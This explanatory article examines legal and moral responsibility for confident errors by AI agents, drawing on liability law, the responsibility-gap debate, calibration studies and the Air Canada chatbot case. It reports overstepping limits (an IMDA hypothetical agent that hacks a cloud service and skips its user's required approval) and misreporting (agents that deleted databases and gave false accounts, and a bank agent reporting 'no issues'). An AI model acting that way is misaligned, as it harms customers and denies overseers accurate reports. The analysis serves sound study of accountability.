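# Who Is Answerable When an Autonomous AI System Is Confidently Wrong

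## What confident error is, and what it means to be answerable

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running code, changing records or sending messages, with little human direction. A confident error is a wrong conclusion that the system reaches through its own reasoning and states or acts on without signalling doubt. The question of who must then explain the failure, put it right and pay for it falls to contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs), regulators and moral philosophy. Courts have barely begun to consider it, and a 2026 overview in the Solicitors Journal found no decision that directly addressed it for agents.

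In an invented case, a bank has an AI agent clear out duplicate accounts. The agent finds two customers named Maria Keller at one address, concludes that they are the same person, closes the newer account, and moves its balance into the older one. It then reports that it removed a duplicate and found no issues. The two customers are mother and daughter. The daughter's rent payment bounces the next morning, and nobody at the bank knows anything is wrong until she calls.

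Every tool worked, the agent had permission to close accounts, and the instruction was sensible. The agent's one mistake was to infer that a shared name and address meant a shared identity, and its cheerful report followed from that inference. A system's own account of what it did (its self-report) repeats whatever the system got wrong.

An ordinary software fault can look much the same from the outside. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes Quoine v B2C2, in which a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update its security credentials. This cut its trading software off from market prices, and trades went through at about 250 times the going rate. Because the software followed fixed rules, investigators could identify the omission that caused the error, and the Singapore court could even consider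 what the programmer had known when writing the code. The bank's agent, by contrast, has no line of code stating that the two Kellers are one woman.

Misuse is easier to distinguish from confident error, because the wrongdoing comes from a person. If an employee with a grudge had told the agent to close the daughter's account, the agent would have carried out a bad instruction correctly.

An agent that breaks a rule it has on record is harder to distinguish from one that is confidently wrong. In a hypothetical that IMDA's working group of lawyers discussed, a user, Alice, tells her assistant to sign up for a class that opens at midnight and to ask her before any high-impact step. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. Its written reasoning describes this as a high-impact action and records that it would normally consult Alice, but that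 she is asleep. The Keller agent's reasoning would contain no such passage, because on its reading of the facts there was no rule to set aside. Written reasoning is unreliable evidence, though. IMDA warns that models generate it as language output, not as a direct trace of how they reached a decision, and that it may omit steps. The definition of confident error therefore depends on whether the system signalled doubt, which a record can show, not on what happened inside it.

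### Who controls what

IMDA lists seven kinds of actor around an agent, including tool suppliers and outsiders the agent affects, and notes that one company can fill several roles. Four parties are enough for most disputes.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done for the Kellers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | Training data and methods, safety tests, built-in limits, disclosure of known weaknesses | Test how often the model confuses similar people, and publish the result |
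| Integrator: builds the model into a product or agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps, records | Make the product demand a matching date of birth before any closure |
| Deployer: puts the system to work and gives it access to data and tools | The job, the permissions, the amount of supervision | Let the agent propose closures and leave the closing to staff |
| User: gives the system its task | The wording of the request, the context, any approvals the product asks for | Mention that relatives often share a name and an address |

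In this chain, influence over the model and knowledge of its use belong to different parties. The developer can change how the model behaves but, as IMDA observes, has little insight into where it will be used. The bank knows exactly how closing an account affects a customer but can do almost nothing to change how the model draws inferences. The daughter bears the loss but has no control over the model or its use.

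### Why nobody sues the agent

An AI agent cannot be the defendant in a lawsuit over an action it took. As the Solicitors Journal explains, only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. An AI system is not a legal person, and it owns nothing that could be used to pay a judgment. Courts have instead looked to the people and companies that designed, authorised or used the software.

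Some lawyers have considered changing this. The New Law Journal reported that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option"; the commissioners thought AI was not yet advanced enough to warrant it but might be in the near future. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that agents may come to operate at scale with no owner whom anyone can find, and that third parties and the state will then need some way to hold the AI itself accountable. That is a real problem for ownerless agents, but the Kellers' bank is easy to find and has money. Making the agent a legal person with no assets would leave the daughter worse off if it let the bank shift the blame to the agent.

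Being answerable covers both accountability and liability, and a failure can involve one without the other. Accountability is the duty to explain a failure and face its consequences, before a court, a regulator, a client or the public. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or otherwise answer for harm. If the bank restores the account within the hour and refunds every fee, the daughter may have no loss left to claim for, but a regulator can still ask why software could close accounts without review. Hong Kong's banking regulator has told boards and senior managers that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions", which means they must explain failures but leaves open who must pay for the harm.

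### The legal routes

To get compensation, a claimant needs a legal basis for a claim against a particular person or company. The outlines below follow English law and related legal systems.

Contract law enforces the promises parties make to each other. The daughter has a contract with her bank and can rely on it without proving how the agent reasoned. Her landlord is not a party to that contract and ordinarily cannot rely on it. Parties with more bargaining power can also use their terms to shift the risk onto others.

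Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable type of loss. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* observes that integrators and deployers are more likely to face such claims unless contracts shift the risk. The law firm calls them the "squeezed middle" because an integrator may be unable to pass on to the model's developer the risks that its customers refuse to take.

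Negligent misstatement is the branch of negligence law that deals with careless statements. Someone who gives information or advice and takes on responsibility for its accuracy may have to compensate a person who reasonably relied on it. This branch matters because it covers purely financial loss, which negligence law otherwise seldom compensates.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage that a defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Countries differ on whether software counts as a product. Singapore's narrow rules, for instance, do not cover losses from AI.

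Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. It applies only when a legal person has done wrong. The bank's AI agent is not a legal person, so the bank is not vicariously liable for it, though it may be for a clerk who used the agent carelessly.

A non-delegable duty stays with its holder no matter who does the work. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is the standard example. In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could owe such a duty to a pupil injured in a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor.

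### The responsibility gap

Most of these routes assume that some person had enough to do with the harm to answer for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias denied this for machines that learn. He starts from the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle well. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is answerable, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, even an unwritten one, marks where control passes from the maker to the user.

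Learning machines upset this arrangement, in Matthias's account, for five reasons:

1. Programmers lose control over what they make. A programmer who writes every line can explain and correct every line. A neural network spreads what it has learned across its internal weights, where nobody can read it directly, and engineers can only probe it with tests.
2. The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour. What it does depends on the people and situations it meets, which the maker can neither predict nor control.
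3. Useful machines must learn while they work, and learning by trial involves error. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour and so makes the executive miss a costly meeting. The mistake is a condition of the elevator's learning at all.
4. Human supervision is often impossible, in principle or for economic reasons, because the machine has better information than its supervisor or acts too fast. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in regions with no senior pathologist.
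5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

If all this holds, the gap is that society keeps using the machine even though nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be justly responsible for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates this gap for today's agents, arguing that neither the developer nor the user can predict what the agent will do, even though the user wrote the prompt.

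Some of the premises fit modern agents better than others. Learning on the job is less central than it was for Matthias's elevator, because a language model often keeps nothing from one call to the next unless engineers add a memory. The premise about surroundings fits better, since the Keller agent went wrong because of what it found in the bank's files. The supervision premise looks weakest. Matthias rejects a human check on the cancer program because the program exists for places that have no expert. A bank has staff who could compare two dates of birth, but it bought the agent to save their time, so somebody decided for economic reasons not to supervise it.

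The main reply to Matthias builds on decisions of that kind. Although nobody chose to merge the Kellers, people did choose to deploy the agent, authorise it to close accounts and leave its work unreviewed. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) places responsibility with the organisations that decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to grant it and what evidence to keep. Some members of IMDA's working group went further, arguing that because everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, those who build and use them can be taken to have foreseen and accepted that risk. Matthias partly concedes the point in his footnotes, where he allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings.

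A related reply is that control moves to another party instead of vanishing. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, uses British law on self-driving vehicles as its model. Under that law, responsibility passes from the person in the seat to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle drives itself. The brief proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, with liability moving from user to developer as the user's control shrinks.

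Much of the disagreement is about how precisely a person must foresee a harm. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so is no useful answer about responsibility. Negligence law is less demanding. A defendant must be able to foresee the type of harm, but generally not how it comes about. So the bank did not have to foresee the Kellers' case in particular, only that an agent with power to close accounts would some day close the wrong one, which is easy to foresee.

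This considerably narrows the gap for confident errors inside an assigned task but does not close it, because an agent with wide powers can cause a type of harm that nobody had reason to expect. IMDA's group also accepted that an accident might happen even if every party takes reasonable care. The victim then bears the loss unless the law imposes strict liability or somebody has bought insurance. Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of his argument, which makes it hard to see how much they can differ. Under a strict liability rule, the daughter can receive compensation without a court finding anyone at fault.

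California has banned the most direct use of the gap as a defence. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Some developers had tried that argument before then, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This lets a company argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is closer to Matthias's argument than the banned defence is.

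### Whom people blame

Judges often rely on common sense about causes, so it helps to know how ordinary people judge causation when AI is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system hacks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants scored each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

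One experiment varied who chose the goal and who chose the method. These are the average scores:

| Version of the story | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Once the AI had picked the method, letting it pick the goal as well did not significantly change how much participants thought it caused the loss. But participants judged humans and machines differently. The researchers also swapped the roles, so an AI gave the vague order and a human decided to hack the bank. Participants then rated the human above 90 for causing the loss and the AI below 30.

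Another experiment added a developer. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and the user had asked only for money and left the system unsupervised. Participants judged that the developer had caused the outcome about as much as the AI had. Their scores for the user fell significantly, while those for the AI hardly changed. In the other version, the developer had found the weakness but released the system anyway to beat competitors, and a malicious user ordered the hack. Participants blamed the user most but thought the developer was best placed to foresee the outcome.

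The user's causal score also depended on how the story described the AI. When the AI had chosen the hacking, the score dropped from 51 to 25 if the story split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. A lawyer defending a user would therefore want the jury to hear about these components.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans causally responsible even when an AI takes the leading role. The results support a narrower conclusion, since Matthias argued that blaming people for such machines would be unjust, not that people wouldn't do it. The developer in every story had also done something wrong, whereas the gap concerns cases in which everyone took care. Every story involved a bank hack rather than an honest mistake. Participants tended to give higher scores to whoever seemed to intend the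 harm, and nobody intends harm in a confident error. The results therefore leave open how people would divide the blame for the Kellers' accounts.

### When the delegate does not say it is unsure

A bank that lets a clerk close accounts relies on the clerk to ask when unsure whether two customers named Maria Keller are the same person, though it rarely writes this down. Clerks have good reason to ask because they know a wrong closure can lead to a reprimand, a missed promotion or dismissal. An AI agent has nothing comparable at stake. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry": the consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system, not on the component that selected the action. Engineers can retrain the model or remove its permissions afterwards, but that prospect gives the agent no personal reason to hesitate.

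Developers can train a model to ask when it is uncertain, and many safeguards depend on this, including Alice's instruction to check with her before high-impact steps. IMDA's group discussed a broader version, in which routine, low-risk tasks run with people handling only the exceptions, and significant decisions wait for human approval. How well this works depends on who decides which cases need approval. If the bank requires a person to approve every closure, the agent must wait for approval whatever it has concluded. But if the agent decides which closures are doubtful enough to show someone, the Keller accounts go through as routine, because nothing in its reasoning marked them as doubtful.

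Coding agents overestimate their own success when researchers ask them to predict it, so a high confidence score is a poor reason to skip the check. Adding a human approver at the end does not necessarily help, because someone who sees only the agent's summary will probably miss the error and take the blame for it. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should not also be its only approver and auditor. At the bank, a separate program that compared dates of birth before any account was closed would have prevented this closure.

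## Coding agents asked to predict their own success

A bank that cannot have staff check every account closure could ask its agent how confident it is in each one and review only the doubtful cases. This works only if the agent tends to be less confident when its work is wrong. Programming is a good place to check this, because automated tests can determine whether the work succeeded.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 programming tasks and collected estimates of success before, during and after the work. The estimates were usually far too high and barely separated solved tasks from unsolved ones.

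### How the experiment worked

The researchers drew the tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software problems. A typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files, and an attempt can take around 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. Each attempt produced a patch, a set of code changes, and tests then showed whether it solved the problem.

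A separate agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Strictly speaking, then, the experiment measures how well a model judges work by another copy of itself. Using one model for both jobs meant that differences between the estimates came from what the estimating agent could see and what it was told to do, and not from one model being cleverer than another. There were four versions:

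- Before the work, the agent saw the task description and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw everything the working agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct.
- In a second review after the work, it saw the same patch but had instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The estimating agents could read and search the code but could not run the tests. A company could let its reviewing agent run them, so the results apply only to reviews done without running tests.

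| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 0.3.

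On 25 of the tasks, GPT and Gemini judged both their own patches and each other's, and both models were overconfident about both sets. Both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, so favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. Buying the reviewing agent from a different vendor would therefore not have solved the problem.

### Calibration and discrimination

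Confidence scores can be too high or too low on average, and they can also fail to show which tasks went wrong.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success: of the tasks an agent rates 80% likely to succeed, 80% should succeed. The usual measure of how far an agent falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the estimates into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and average those gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

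$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of estimates in group $b$, $N$ is the total number, $\bar{c}_b$ is the group's average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ is its success rate. Suppose an agent rates five tasks at 90% and solves three of them, a gap of 30 points. It rates five more at 50% and solves two, a gap of 10 points. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.20. Kaddour and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.42 for GPT, 0.66 for Gemini and 0.37 for Claude in ordinary review after the work.

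Discrimination is the ability of a score to separate successes from failures, regardless of how high the scores are on average. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an agent gives two solved tasks 80% and 60%, and two failed tasks 70% and 50%. The solved task has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a solved and a failed task, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

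| Model | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them. The intervals are wide because there were only 100 tasks and, for Gemini, only 22 successes. Just one interval, for Claude looking for bugs, lies entirely above 0.5. The experiment is strong evidence that the agents were overconfident, but much weaker evidence about how well they could tell good work from bad.

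All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than in ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information beforehand. The differences are not statistically significant, but one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests how seeing a patch might make an estimate worse. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because it was unclear what the browser's engine called the setting. The reviewing agent gave 82% after seeing a tidy-looking patch, but the patch failed.

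### Doubt during the work

An agent that grows less confident as it goes wrong could stop and ask for help. Confidence fell during the work. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its real success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

This drop in confidence was mostly uninformative because it occurred on tasks the agents went on to solve as well as on tasks they failed. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by 38 on the tasks it failed. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last checkpoints, but the size of its drop in confidence had no significant relationship with the outcome. A company that halted every run when confidence fell would have stopped some runs that were going to succeed.

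### What recalibration can and cannot fix

Average overconfidence is easy to correct once a company has a record of past estimates and outcomes. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to that record and uses it to adjust each estimate. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

The curve cannot show which tasks failed, because it gives equal estimates the same new value and keeps the rest in the same order. If a good patch and a faulty one both scored 85%, both might now score 38%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change. An agent that rated every task at 35% and solved 35% of them would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose which patches to check.

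Recalibration is still worth doing, because a manager who sees a predicted success rate of 35% instead of 73% will probably not let the agent work alone. But the manager must then check everything, which the prediction was meant to avoid.

Looking for bugs also lowered the estimates, cutting the calibration error to 0.30 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points). The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini and 16 compared with 8 for Claude. A useful reviewer should lower its estimates more on failures, but with so few tasks this difference could be chance.

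Agents told to look for bugs caught some real faults. One patch for the online catalogue OpenLibrary added a missing book identifier to the list of data to fetch. An agent with ordinary review instructions found the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. An agent told to look for bugs traced the data further, noticed that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. The bug-hunting review cost about 52 cents per task instead of 23, which is cheap compared with most of the mistakes a company would want to catch.

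### What an approval threshold lets through

The obvious use for these scores, which Kaddour and colleagues describe, is to accept work automatically when the estimate is high and send the rest to a person. The following calculation uses their pooled figures to illustrate what that would mean.

The three models together failed 216 of 300 attempts, or 72%. Ordinary review gave an estimate of 0.7 or more to 72% of failures, which matches the failure rate only by coincidence. A company that accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 0.7 would let through about 52 faulty patches per 100 tasks. Even if it also accepted all 28 good patches, 65% of the accepted work would be faulty.

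Bug-hunting review cut the share of failures rated 0.7 or more to 45%, or about 32 faulty patches. That is a large improvement, but most of the accepted patches would still be faulty.

These numbers pool models with different success rates on tasks that were hard for all of them, so companies should not expect exactly the same results. Raising the threshold might not help much. Gemini's estimates after the work clustered near 100% whether it had succeeded or failed, so no threshold would separate the two.

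### Better confidence scores

A company could compute a confidence score from the way an agent worked instead of asking the agent how confident it is. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents one such method, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each. The method reduces the probabilities from a whole run to 48 statistics, such as how they change from one step to the next, how much they vary within a step, and their values at the beginning and end. A simple statistical model then learns from past runs which patterns tend to precede failure.

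On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.454 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.102, and raised the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so the score was well calibrated but still poor at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

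The method also transfers badly between unlike tasks. When the researchers trained it on simple factual questions and applied it to GPQA, the calibration error was 0.304, three times as high as when they trained it on GPQA itself. A version trained on seven tests did better on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that was not among them. Its calibration error of 0.118 was the lowest of any version on GAIA, but its AUROC of 0.647 was below the 0.686 of a version trained on GAIA.

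So a bank would do best to train the method on its own past closures, after finding out which were wrong. It would also need a model whose provider reveals the token probabilities. Seven of the eight tests were questions with answers, and the models included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old. Whether the method would catch a mistaken action in a company's records is an open question.

Developers can also train the agent itself to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, made an agent state its confidence $c$ at every step and rewarded it according to how the whole attempt turned out, with $Y = 1$ for success and $Y = 0$ for failure:

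$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

An agent that states 0.9 confidence in its success and then fails receives a reward of 0.19, while one that states 0.2 and fails receives 0.96. Under this rule, overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward, which is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success.

Hathidara trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, when only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The AUROC over the first three steps, which is better evidence of foresight, rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

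Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines. One is recognising which tasks the agent is likely to fail, and training improved this from the first step. The other is telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. Training did not improve this in ALFWorld. In a second environment, TextWorld, training improved it early in an attempt, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

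This evidence comes from small models in text environments, so it may well not carry over to a bank. If it did, a trained agent might learn that two customers with the same name at the same address are a difficult case and flag it for staff, which would have saved the daughter's account. But if the bank ran the agent twice on the Kellers and got two different answers, the confidence scores would be little help in choosing between them.

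### When an agent doubts its own conclusion

Better training might make an agent doubt its wrong conclusions, but Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an agent should sometimes keep a conclusion it doubts. Philosophers call someone "epistemically akratic" if they believe something while also judging that the belief is unjustified. Agolli's reason is that the process that keeps the conclusion in place may use information that the agent's self-assessment cannot reach.

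Agolli shows how this could happen with a hypothetical set of 1,000 conclusions that a reliable critic has warned against. Of these, 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. An internal signal is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. The agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, gaining a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and losing a point for each unsound one. It scores 50, whereas dropping every conclusion would score zero.

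The self-assessment has no access to this signal but uses a different clue, and it is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases. However, it marks as wrong 101 of the conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those are sound. Letting it veto conclusions would cut the agent's score from 50 to 37. A critic that is right 92% of the time can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent, because in those cases the agent has other evidence for its conclusion.

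The argument needs two assumptions that may not hold in practice. The first is that models have this kind of hidden signal about whether their reasoning is sound, and Agolli accepts that no study has yet shown this in current models. The second, built into the scoring, is that a wrong conclusion does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. In the example, the veto becomes the better policy once a mistake does about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct conclusion does good, and closing the wrong customer's account surely harms a bank more than that.

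Agolli's practical advice, which does not depend on those numbers, is that an objection from the self-assessment should lead to a check. An objection can also justify delaying an irreversible action, even when the agent is right to keep its conclusion. In another of the paper's examples, which resembles the Keller case, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Here the self-assessment's objection is justified, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the conclusion or the objection is mistaken, so somebody has to look at the ledger.

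Telling an agent to check its work may achieve little. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran agents more than 18,000 times on four scientific tasks and varied how strongly the instructions asked for verification. The strictest instructions told the agent not to submit an answer unless its own verification was convincing. The instructions had little effect on how the agents verified their work, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed their behaviour substantially. This favours having the integrator build a date-of-birth check into the product over instructing the agent to be careful.

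### What has changed with newer models

Kaddour and colleagues tested models that their makers have since replaced. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the latest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test. They rated their own confidence after each task.

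Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Part of the gain in calibration may reflect better performance. An agent that always reports 75% confidence becomes well calibrated once it succeeds 75% of the time, even if it has learned nothing about its own mistakes.

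More capable models also produce fewer failures for a review to miss. If only 10 tasks in 100 fail and the review still rates 72% of those failures at 0.7 or more, about seven faulty results are approved instead of 52. That is much better for the company, though a person spot-checking the approved work would also be less likely to find one.

Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident, because a confident, correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and calibration improved without those tasks. Bad tests could have exaggerated the gaps in the coding experiment too, although it would take a great many of them to explain differences of 34 to 55 points.

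The most current evidence on models now on sale concerns factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, and allows models to decline to answer. Of the questions a model did not get right, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answered wrongly. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12 has a rate of 18 out of 30, or 60%.

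Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for each of two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort is about 57%, calculated from its other scores on the test.

A high hallucination rate does not always mean many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. A less accurate model that guessed less often could have a lower hallucination rate and still be less useful. A company should look at both measures, since accuracy affects how often the model is wrong and the hallucination rate affects how often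 it gives a warning when it lacks the answer.

Models have tended to make fewer confident mistakes over time. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In October the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, so these rates are not directly comparable with current ones.

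Declining to answer a factual question is easier than noticing a bad inference in the middle of a job. The bank's agent had an answer about the Kellers, but it was wrong. A low hallucination rate is a good sign in a model, but it doesn't replace testing the agent on the work it will do.

### What a company can foresee

Legal foreseeability is a separate question, but since February 2026 anyone choosing a coding agent could have read that leading models gave high scores to most of their failed work. A company that uses such a score as its only check can expect some faulty work to pass, though it cannot know which. It can also expect the agent's report to be wrong along with the work, as happened when agents deleted company databases and gave false accounts of their actions.

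A successful pilot does not rule this out either. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of the configurations they tried, repeating a run under identical settings changed whether the agent finished. In the customer-service tests, agents most often broke the rules by getting a charge or refund wrong, which is relevant to a bank.

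Studies of code patches and airline bookings are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a bank's duplicate accounts, especially if the bank uses a newer model than the ones studied. The bank is best placed to find out, because it holds the accounts and can discover which ones belong to the same person. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum reliability standards before an agent moves from a trial to live work, with stricter standards where nobody reviews the result. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unfit to act alone.

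The Kellers' bank could have tested the agent this way on several hundred pairs of accounts that staff had already checked, including those of relatives who share a name and an address, and recorded its confidence each time. Repeating the test a few times would have shown whether the agent's answers were stable. If it had merged some of the relatives' accounts at 90% confidence, the bank would have known before launch that it could not rely on the confidence score to protect such customers.

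## The Air Canada chatbot: a company answers for a false statement

Even a company that tests its AI system carefully cannot know which answers will be wrong, and customers will act on some of the wrong ones. The best-known ruling on who pays when that happens is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on false information from its website chatbot.

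Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower rate by sending a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims made after the journey.

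Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There was no evidence of whether the employee discussed claiming the reduction afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative saw a screenshot of the chat in February 2023 and admitted that it contained "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

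Moffatt claimed $880. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers worked out what two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges, and awarded the difference, $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (Two $10 slips in the decision's addition made the award $20 lower than its own method implied.)

### What Moffatt had to prove

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian counterpart of negligent misstatement. Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term, but Rivers read the complaint that way and went through the five things Moffatt had to prove.

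Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The statement was misleading, since the policy page contradicted it.

Air Canada was liable only if it had also been careless. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and Rivers found that the airline had not. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page of its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

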